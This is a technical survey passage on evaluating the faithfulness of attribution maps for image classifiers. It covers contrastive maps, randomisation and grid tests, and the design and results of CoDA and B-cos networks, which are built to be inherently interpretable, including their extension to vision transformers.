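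Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. They suggest that maps made from these gradients usually look sensible because the logits contain information about what typical images of each class look like. The maps improved when they trained networks to strengthen this information and got worse when they trained networks to weaken it. A clear map for an image of a husky may therefore reflect what huskies look like in general rather than what distinguishes them from wolves.

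*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) builds contrastive maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. On a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals in almost the same way for either class, while the contrastive map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?" *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the margin to automatically extracted concepts instead of pixels. It can also average the results over images that a network confuses, which gives a global profile of the boundary between two classes.

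A contrastive map depends on the alternative. In a network with 1,000 classes, every decision has 999 such maps. In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed combining them:

map for class t = φₜ − Σ αₛφₛ

where φₛ is the ordinary map for class s and αₛ is that class's share of the probability not assigned to t. For most gradient-based methods, this is proportional to a map of the class's probability instead of its logit. The influence of other classes' scores, which led Simonyan and colleagues to avoid probabilities, is an advantage when explaining a choice between classes.

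Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on a network that recognises bird species. They used images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. The ordinary maps for the top two classes were much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. The researchers then kept only the regions that counted for or against a class, blurred the rest and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. These are the average shares for the second most likely class:

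| | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Only regions that count for the class | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Only regions that count against the class | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM scored as evidence against the class were kept, the class's share rose, though it should have fallen. With the contrastive map, the share moved as it should in both directions. This is good evidence that contrastive maps find what separates two classes. But they show only where the distinguishing features are, so they don't answer Rudin's further complaint that a heatmap leaves out how the network uses a region.

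### How often class maps overlap

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Rudin's second premise. For each image, they made one map for the most likely class and another for the second most likely, then measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They sampled 1,000 images for each of four networks, kept those the network had classified correctly, and tested Grad-CAM and four of its variants.

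| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, so Rudin's premise is often true but depends on the method and the network. It also depends on the layer, since only Score-CAM and CASE still passed when the researchers took the maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer.

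CASE is their own contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction:

γ′ = γ − (γ·γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

where γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ is the average. Because the method removes shared evidence by design, it's not surprising that its maps overlap less.

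Neither result shows whether a map is faithful. Accurate maps could overlap heavily if the top two classes are similar, such as two breeds of terrier. Two maps of random noise would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass the test easily.

### Randomisation tests

A map can fail in a more basic way if it depends on the picture but hardly at all on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps, and proposes two tests for this problem.

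In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and made a new map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

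The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. This sharpened version of Grad-CAM had helped online workers in Selvaraju and colleagues' study recognise which object a map depicted, so a map can be useful to viewers and still reveal little about what the network learned.

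The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on the measure. The maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomised, because these methods multiply the gradient by the picture. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

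Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores extremely well. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly with SSIM, a measure of image similarity that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so the similarity is very low, which counts as a good result.

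Failing a randomisation test is not conclusive either. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, and a faithful map should give it no importance before or after randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that bypass each layer also preserve much of the original signal, and Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. They also blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. On that test, guided backpropagation and LRP, which do badly on randomisation tests, did better than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients.

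Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. With these images, guided backpropagation passes, and its maps highlight the right object.

Researchers now mostly treat randomisation as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, uses it to check that the maps depend on the trained weights, not to prove that the maps are scientifically valid.

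Researchers still do not agree on how to measure similarity between maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SSIM is the only measure that detects a change in the maps of a method called SplitLRP, at about 0.5, while two others stay close to 1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a built-in map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests little change, but only 11% of the patches in the top tenth were the same, about what chance would produce.

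Williamson and colleagues note that these tests compare maps from different networks, not maps of different classes from the same network. So Grad-CAM can pass them and still give nearly the same map for two classes.

### Grids of images

The grid pointing game does compare classes. Researchers tile several images of different classes into one picture, often two by two, and make a map for each class. The score for a class is the share of positive attribution that falls on its own tile:

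score = positive attribution on the tile / positive attribution on the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and one spread evenly over four tiles scores 0.25. The game would detect the failure in Rudin's example, because if a method produced the same map for all four classes, the four scores would add up to 1 and average 0.25. Böhle and colleagues also use this game to evaluate B-cos networks.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran the game on two networks, using images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence when shown alone. The gradient methods did poorly when applied to the input pixels, with positive attribution almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer, where it is usually applied, but there it explains only the final step of the computation, which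 is an easier task. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the same layer.

The game may make a faithful map look wrong, because the network processes the whole grid at once. In one grid, two tiles showed different breeds of dog, and the features of one dog raised the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be faithful.

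Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a setting called DiFull. They passed each tile through the network separately and gave it its own classification step, so nothing outside a tile could affect its class score. Any attribution outside the tile is therefore wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

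The gradient methods were nearly perfect in DiFull, since the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the output. It gives each of the last layer's grids a single weight for the entire picture, so a pattern that matters in one corner is highlighted in the other as well. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradients across the picture, avoided this mistake. The results were very similar in DiPart, a less artificial setting where some information can cross between neighbouring tiles.

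These results differ from those of the randomisation tests because the two kinds of test detect different faults. Guided backpropagation fails the weight test but does almost perfectly in DiFull, while Grad-CAM does the reverse. DiFull can show that a map includes something the network couldn't have used, but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show which parts of the correct tile mattered. A method that highlighted random pixels within that tile would get a perfect score.

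Pixels in different photographs don't line up, but the correct tile in a grid is always in the same place, so maps can be meaningfully averaged over many images. Rao and colleagues' method for this, AggAtt, sorts the maps by score, divides them into six groups and averages each group. The two groups at each end are small, containing the outermost 2% of maps and the next 3%, so that rare failures remain visible. In DiFull, the averages showed that RISE, which covers random parts of the image, worked well for about half the images and gave noisy maps for the rest.

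In the same study, blurring the Integrated Gradients maps of one network, VGG11, made them score higher than Grad-CAM in the grid game, even though the maps explained the full network. Blurring also helped input times gradient on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that recentres the signals between layers and so scrambles their signs. When they tested a VGG11 with this step, the benefit disappeared there too, so a method that works on one network may fail on another.

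### Deletion and insertion curves

Other tests alter the image rather than the network. A deletion curve plots the score of the predicted class as pixels are removed in order of attribution, highest first. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the score rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result.

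If the curve tracks a logit, adding the same function to every logit changes the result without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

A map can produce a steep curve without explaining the choice between two classes. In the wolf example, removing the animal cuts the "wolf" logit from 5.5 to 1.5, a much larger drop than removing the snow causes. But removing the animal also cuts the "husky" logit, and the probability of "wolf" rises slightly, from 69% to 73%. Removing the snow lowers that probability from 69% to 45% and reverses the decision.

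Williamson and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they covered the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in confidence. On VGG, confidence fell by 0.15 with both LayerCAM and Score-CAM but by 0.13 with CASE, although CASE was the only one of the three to pass the overlap test on that network. Their explanation is that regions shared by several classes can matter more for confidence than regions that distinguish one class.

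A partly restored image may also get a high score for different reasons than the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests this by switching off the internal channels that supported the original prediction and measuring how much of the insertion score remains. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score. Switching off the supporting channels reduced the score substantially for the standard methods, as it should if the restored images rely on those channels. But unconstrained EQO kept 79% of its score, so its restored images must have relied largely on other channels.

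### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse why such tests give conflicting results. They break each criterion down into three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to compare with the original.
- **Assessment:** which change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour.
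- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number.

They describe eight criteria in these terms, including insertion curves. The framework covers only tests that alter the inputs to a fixed model, so it does not include randomisation tests.

To show how criteria can rank maps differently, they construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps by three criteria. Infidelity measures how inaccurately the map predicts the effect of each change. Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when only the map's top two features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those two are removed. The best result for each criterion is in bold.

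| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map does best on one of the three criteria. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features on their own produce an output of only 1, because the features interact and their combined effect can't be inferred from their separate effects. The results differ because the criteria measure different things, not because of measurement error.

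Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A map can't be accurate until someone specifies what its scores mean. The same scores could describe what happens when one feature changes, which features are enough for the output, or which ones it depends on. The right criterion depends on how people will use the explanation. By this reasoning, a map meant to explain why a classifier chose "wolf" over "husky" should be tested on the difference between the two scores, not on the "wolf" score alone.

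In their lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a refusal notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

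Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such interactions. They conclude that a lender who uses the SHAP-style ranking has to justify letting shares of a joint effect determine which reasons the applicant sees.

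## Networks that reduce to one linear map for each input

Post-hoc attribution maps can be unfaithful, and tests of faithfulness often disagree. Many image classifiers already have an exact summary of each decision, because their layers reduce to a single linear map for any given input, but people can't read this map. CoDA networks and B-cos networks also reduce to a single linear map for each input, and they are designed so that training makes the map readable.

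### Linear regions

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, every unit is therefore either on or off. A unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, while a unit that is off contributes nothing, so what remains of the network is linear. Here is a network with two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5)

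h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input | Units that are on | Network reduces to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 5 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | h₁ and h₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 | 0 |

Each formula holds for every input that turns on the same units. A set of inputs that share a formula is a linear region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes a ReLU classifier as a finite set of flat-sided regions, with a linear function plus a constant on each. All the classes share the same regions, so one expression covers the whole network:

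f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

The matrix W(x) has one row of weights per class, and b(x) collects the effects of the biases. *SpecXAI* (2023) points out that differentiating the network at an input gives W(x) directly, so there is no need to find the regions first. The gradient map of a ReLU network therefore contains the exact weights that apply throughout the input's region.

A small network in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) divides the plane into only three regions, but according to *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022), the maximum number grows exponentially with depth, although the average does not. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) extracts rules from the regions of networks that control autonomous systems. A list of all the regions of a large image classifier would be useless as a global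 explanation, but each decision involves only one region.

### An exact map that is hard to read

*SpecXAI* is too optimistic about images when it argues that, since people consider linear models interpretable, a ReLU network is "effectively" interpretable for any specific input. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) computed input-times-gradient maps for several ResNets, a widely used type of convolutional network. The maps were noisy and did not show particularly relevant features.

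The small example above suggests why. Moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) switches on a single unit, which changes the weight on x₁ from 1 to −1 and triples the weight on x₂. An image classifier has many units that can switch like this. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that switching breaks up coherent features, because a ReLU removes any part of a feature that falls below zero, and a slight change in the picture can bring it back.

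The noise comes from the network, not from a mistake in the explanation. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how smoothly their units switched on. On three image datasets, the gradient maps became grainier as the units got closer to a true ReLU. The researchers conclude that the grain reflects the network's reliance on very fine detail. Smoothing the map afterwards makes it easier to read, but the smoothed map in effect explains a smoother network than the one that made the decision, so getting a map that is both exact and readable requires changing the network itself.

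### Dynamic linearity

CoDA and B-cos networks are both dynamically linear, meaning they compute f(x) = W(x)x. *B-cos GNNs* specifies that W(x) depends only on the input and the trained parameters. A ReLU network without biases is also dynamically linear. So is any chain of dynamically linear layers, because the layers' matrices multiply into one.

The definition is easy to satisfy, so it guarantees little by itself. For any output f(x) and any nonzero input x, the weights f(x)x/‖x‖² satisfy it, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If the output is 2 at (3, 4), these weights are 0.24 and 0.32, and the two inputs receive scores of 0.72 and 1.28. The scores add up to 2, but they would be the same for every network that outputs 2 at this point. A useful W(x) has to come from the network's own layers, and there has to be some reason to expect that people can interpret its rows.

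Weight-input alignment is meant to supply that reason. It is the cosine of the angle between a unit's weights and its input, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the weights point towards the part of the image that raised the output, a picture of the weights will resemble that part.

### CoDA networks

The basic component of a CoDA network is a unit that computes a new weight vector for every input:

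w(x) = g(Mx + b)

output = w(x) · x

Here M is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and g rescales the result so that its length is at most 1. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

output = ‖w(x)‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w(x)) ≤ ‖x‖

The unit comes close to this limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. If M could be any matrix, the unit could achieve this trivially by copying every input into the weights. The design prevents this by limiting the rank of M, which is the number of independent patterns it can reproduce. Training then has to favour the patterns that occur most often.

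Böhle, Fritz and Schiele demonstrated this with a rank-3 unit and 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After they trained the unit to maximise its output, the three main directions of M were the original digits without the noise. In a classifier, training raises the output for the correct class and lowers it for the others, so the weights should pick out patterns typical of a class. One simple classifier misclassified a 3 with an unusually long top stroke as a 5. Its weights for "3" were negative along the extra part of the stroke, so that part counted as evidence against the correct answer.

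Training stops improving alignment once the network is confident. Dividing the final outputs by a constant T, called the temperature, counteracts this. With a higher T, the network must produce larger raw outputs to become confident, and it can do so only through better alignment. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, a higher T made the maps better at locating the correct image in a grid. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.6% at T = 10 to 93.2% at T = 1,000.

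The maps also changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's layers, so they passed that basic check. The main drawback was slow training. On 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs, a CoDA network reached 76.5% accuracy, against 79.2% for the best of several ResNet-50 networks trained in the same way. The researchers had no result for the full dataset.

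### The B-cos transform

B-cos networks get a similar effect from ordinary, fixed weights. An ordinary unit computes the dot product

w · x = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w)

Böhle and colleagues made two changes to it in 2022. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 and raised the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign(cos(x, w))

Because the weight vector has length 1, ‖x‖ × cos(x, w) is just the dot product w · x. Taking it out of the formula leaves

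B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ × (w · x)

A B-cos unit is therefore a linear unit whose output shrinks when the weights and the input are badly aligned. There is no shrinking when B = 1, but any higher B makes the unit nonlinear, so the network can do without ReLUs. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 paper *Decoupled Networks* had already tried an equivalent function with B = 2, but to improve performance rather than interpretability.

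The table shows the output for an input of length 5.

| Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The output cannot exceed 5, the length of the input, because the cosine is at most 1. An ordinary unit has no such limit, because lengthening its weights increases its output whenever the cosine is positive. A B-cos unit can increase its output for a given input only by turning its weights towards that input. This alignment matters more when B is higher. At a cosine of 0.6, the unit produces 60% of its maximum when B = 1 but only 28% when B = 2.5.

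### Why training aligns the weights

Each unit has a maximum output for a given input, so the whole network does too. The network reaches its maximum only if the units in each layer are aligned with their inputs. Training favours a high logit for the correct class, so it should turn the weights throughout the network towards patterns typical of that class.

This argument depends on the training loss. In most classifiers, only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so no logit has to be large. Böhle and colleagues instead used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The network can then assign "husky" a high probability only if the "husky" logit is high, whatever the other logits are. This also weakens Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to explaining single logits, because adding the same function to every logit now changes the probabilities.

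The new transform also changes what the weights represent. Böhle and colleagues illustrated this with two classification problems that contrast the same cluster of red points with different sets of other points. When B = 1, the classifier is linear, and the best weights for recognising red differ greatly between the two problems because they represent what separates red from the other points. When B is high, the best weights are the same in both problems and point at the red cluster, so they represent the cluster itself.

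This makes the weights easier to recognise but less useful for explaining why the classifier chose one class over another, since weights that point towards huskies in general may be much like those that point towards wolves. The argument also supports only a tendency towards readable weights, because the same units serve many classes, and binary cross-entropy rewards strongly negative logits for wrong classes as well as positive ones for the right class. Experiments are needed to find out whether deep networks end up with readable weights.

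### A two-layer example

A layer of B-cos units works like a matrix whose rows are the units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its own factor |cos|ᴮ⁻¹. The factors depend on the input, but once the input is known they are just numbers. The matrices of successive layers can then be multiplied together:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) × … × W₂(a₂) × W₁(x) × x = W(x)x

where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers.

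An example network has two units in the first layer and one in the second. Its input is (3, 4), which has length 5. With B = 2, each unit outputs the dot product times the absolute value of the cosine.

| Unit | Its input | Weights | Dot product | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| First layer, unit 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
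| Second layer | (5, 1.8) | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.9409 | 4.70 |

The first unit is perfectly aligned with the input, so it produces the maximum of 5. To collapse the network, multiply each weight vector by its cosine. The first layer becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and the second becomes (0.9409, 0). Combining them gives a single row:

W(x) = 0.9409 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (0.6, 0) = (0.5645, 0.7527)

The contribution of each input is its weight in this row times its value:

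3 × 0.5645 = 1.69

4 × 0.7527 = 3.01

These contributions add up to 4.70, the network's output, so the map is complete. The row changes with the input. At (4, 3), it is (0.4731, 0.6308), both contributions are 1.89, and the output is 3.78.

The second unit has no effect on the direction of the row, because its weight in the second layer is zero, but it does lower the output. If it had produced 0 instead of 1.8, the second layer's input would have aligned perfectly with that layer's weights and the output would have been 5. This effect appears in the map only as slightly smaller contributions from both inputs.

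Satkiewicz and colleagues explain that W(x) equals the gradient for ReLU layers but not in general, because the gradient also includes how W(x) changes with the input. Here the gradient at (3, 4) is about (0.33, 0.93), so input times gradient would give contributions of 1.00 and 3.70. These also add up to 4.70, so both maps are complete. Unlike the gradient, the B-cos map holds the cosine factors fixed at their values for this input.

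### From the matrix to a picture

The contribution map for an image is the row for one class multiplied by the input, value by value, and summed at each pixel. Computing it takes one forward pass to make the prediction and one backward pass to obtain the row. In the same study, LIME needed 500 altered versions of each image.

Böhle and colleagues also display the row itself as a colour picture, and many of these pictures closely resemble the object. Unlike the contribution maps, the pictures include only pixels that contributed positively, and they fade out pixels with small weights. Evidence against a class appears only in the contribution map, whose values add up to the output.

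Subtracting one class's contribution map from another's gives a contrastive map. In tests on photographs for which the network gave two classes similar scores, these maps showed which regions favoured each class.

For some photographs of gondolas and golf carts, the weights matched parts of the background as well as the object. Böhle and colleagues had expected this because training did not require the network to use only the object. A readable map can expose a shortcut, such as relying on the snow behind the wolves, but it does not prevent the network from learning one.

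The same method explains units inside the network, since the layers up to any unit also reduce to a single row. In one layer of a DenseNet-121, the researchers found units that responded to wheels, faces and eyes in various colours, sizes and poses. Another unit responded to watermarks and other text in the images. The 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark was a useful clue to the class even though it had nothing to do with the object in the photograph.

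### Removing the biases

Biases would make the contribution maps incomplete. In the ReLU example at (3, 4), the two inputs contribute 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the output is 2. The missing −5 comes from a bias, not from either input.

The missing part can be large enough to determine the predicted class. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small B-cos networks on CIFAR-10 with biases left in their normalisation layers, which rescale signals between the other layers. In some of these networks, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two most likely classes, so a map of the inputs alone would have omitted most of that difference.

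The 2022 networks therefore had no biases in their layers and no batch normalisation. Their only constant was a term added to every logit at the end. For ImageNet it was about −4.6, which gives each class a probability of 1% when the rest of the network outputs zero. This term is the same for every class and image, so it can't change which class scores highest.

A network without bias terms can still learn a substitute for them. In the 2023 study, some of these networks learned to use the edges of the image, which are present in every picture, as a source of constant positive contributions to all classes. They then used the object as negative evidence against the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but they highlighted the edges of every photograph and were hard to interpret. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again. Setting the target for each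 wrong class to a small positive probability instead of zero prevented the problem by reducing the benefit of negative evidence during training.

### Six colour channels

A digital image normally stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. B-cos networks, like CoDA networks before them, use six:

[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

The input has six channels because black is normally (0, 0, 0), and a weight times zero is zero. A black pixel could never contribute to a class, even if the network recognised an object by its black markings, and bright pixels would be unfairly favoured. With six channels, black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which are vectors of the same length. The correction isn't perfect, because the vector for medium grey, with 0.5 in every channel, is only about 70% as long.

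The extra channels also make it possible to show the weights in colour. Training aligns the direction of the weights with the input but doesn't constrain their length, so the direction alone has to identify the colour. Three channels aren't enough for this, because pure red (1, 0, 0) and a nearly black pixel such as (0.001, 0, 0) point in exactly the same direction. With six channels the two point in very different directions, so the program can read a colour from the weights at each pixel.

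### Results of the 2022 experiments

To test the transform on standard designs, Böhle and colleagues converted four convolutional networks and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. They replaced each ordinary unit with a pair of B-cos units and passed only the larger output to the next layer. This arrangement, called MaxOut, keeps the network dynamically linear because only one unit of each pair is in use for any given input. They also removed the ReLUs and other nonlinear steps. The table compares the accuracy of the B-cos networks with that of publicly available standard versions.

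| Network | Standard | B-cos | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 |
| Inception | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

The accuracy losses are small for such a large change to the networks. With longer training and a different schedule, the B-cos DenseNet-121 also reached 74.4%. But the losses are small partly because the B-cos network is larger. Its paired units double the number of weights, giving it 15.8 million parameters against 7.9 million for the standard one. A narrower B-cos version with 8.0 million parameters reached 73.2%, and one with single units instead of pairs reached 72.6%.

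The experiments on CIFAR-10 isolate the effect of B. The researchers trained the same nine-layer network with different values:

| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

All of these networks used pairs of units. A network with single units and B = 2 reached 91.5% accuracy, so a network whose only nonlinearity is the B-cos transform can still classify well. Published accuracies for standard ResNets with 20 and 56 layers were 91.2% and 93.0%.

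The row for B = 1 is the most informative comparison. That network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, and its contribution maps are as exact as the others, but its weights were hard to recognise as images. As B rose, the weights looked increasingly like the horse or car in the photograph, and the maps became better at locating the correct image in a grid. This is good evidence that alignment, not exactness, makes the maps readable. However, the networks also differed in the scale of their signals, which the researchers had to adjust for each value of B to make training work.

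The ImageNet maps were tested with the grid pointing game on 500 three-by-three grids, where an evenly spread map scores 1/9. The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum of 1 on all four converted networks, higher than every post-hoc method applied to the same networks, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. They also scored higher than the post-hoc methods did on standard networks. LIME and Grad-CAM often scored well, but their results varied widely from grid to grid.

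Two choices probably raised the scores. The researchers built the grids from the images that each network classified most confidently, and they slightly blurred most of the maps so that neighbouring positive and negative attributions could cancel out. They built the grids the same way for the competing methods and blurred those maps too, except the ones from methods that work by altering the image.

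For a ReLU network, the counterpart of the B-cos contribution map is input times gradient. It is exact apart from the biases, yet it scored much lower in the grid game than the B-cos maps did on B-cos networks. Better arithmetic can't explain that gap, so it must come largely from the B-cos network, whose evidence for a class comes more exclusively from the image of that class. A high score therefore shows that the conversion produced a network that is easier to explain, but not that the map would explain the original network, which has different weights and may have relied on other features.

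The converted networks also took up to 60% longer to train and to make predictions than standard networks of the same size, because they had to normalise the weights and compute the cosine factors. Böhle and colleagues expected a better implementation to reduce this slowdown. They had tested only convolutional image classifiers, and left open whether the transform would work in transformers, which were already replacing convolutional networks in many tasks.

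## Later B-cos models for transformers, language, graphs and medical images

The first B-cos networks were convolutional image classifiers with few parts besides the B-cos units. Other networks also contain attention, normalisation and positional encodings. To keep the linear summary exact, researchers have to express each of these as a matrix that depends on the input. Biases and other constants are again the main obstacle. Some later models keep a few of them, so their maps are not quite complete.

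### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from all the tokens. The layer computes how large a share to take from each one, then adds up the tokens' values (the tokens multiplied by a learned matrix V) in those shares:

attention(X) = A(X) V X = W(X)X

where X holds the tokens and A(X) holds the shares. Böhle and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 study that this is already dynamically linear. For a given image, the shares are fixed numbers, like the cosine factors of a B-cos unit. The researchers therefore changed only the linear step after the attention, which they replaced with B-cos units.

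Treating the shares as fixed numbers can hide a token's influence. Suppose a token takes 20% from itself, 20% from a second token and 60% from a third, and the tokens' values are 0, 2 and 6. The output is 4, and the map attributes 0, 0.4 and 3.6 of it to the three tokens. The first token gets no credit, although it helped to set the shares.

Normalisation layers needed more work. Such a layer subtracts the mean of its inputs, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Only the added constant must be removed, because subtracting the inputs' own mean is a linear operation and the division is another factor that depends on the input. When it makes predictions, batch normalisation subtracts an average stored during training. B-cos networks leave out this subtraction because the stored average is also a constant.

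B-cos transformers keep one constant, the learned position vector added to each token, because a transformer cannot otherwise tell where a patch lies. Part of each logit therefore comes from these vectors and not from the pixels. Böhle and colleagues found that the maps were still easy to interpret, and left removing the position vectors to future work.

The table compares B-cos transformers with ordinary transformers trained the same way. The grid scores come from two-by-two grids, where an evenly spread map scores 25%. "IG" stands for Integrated Gradients.

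| Transformer | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos accuracy | B-cos map, grid score | IG on the B-cos network | IG on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
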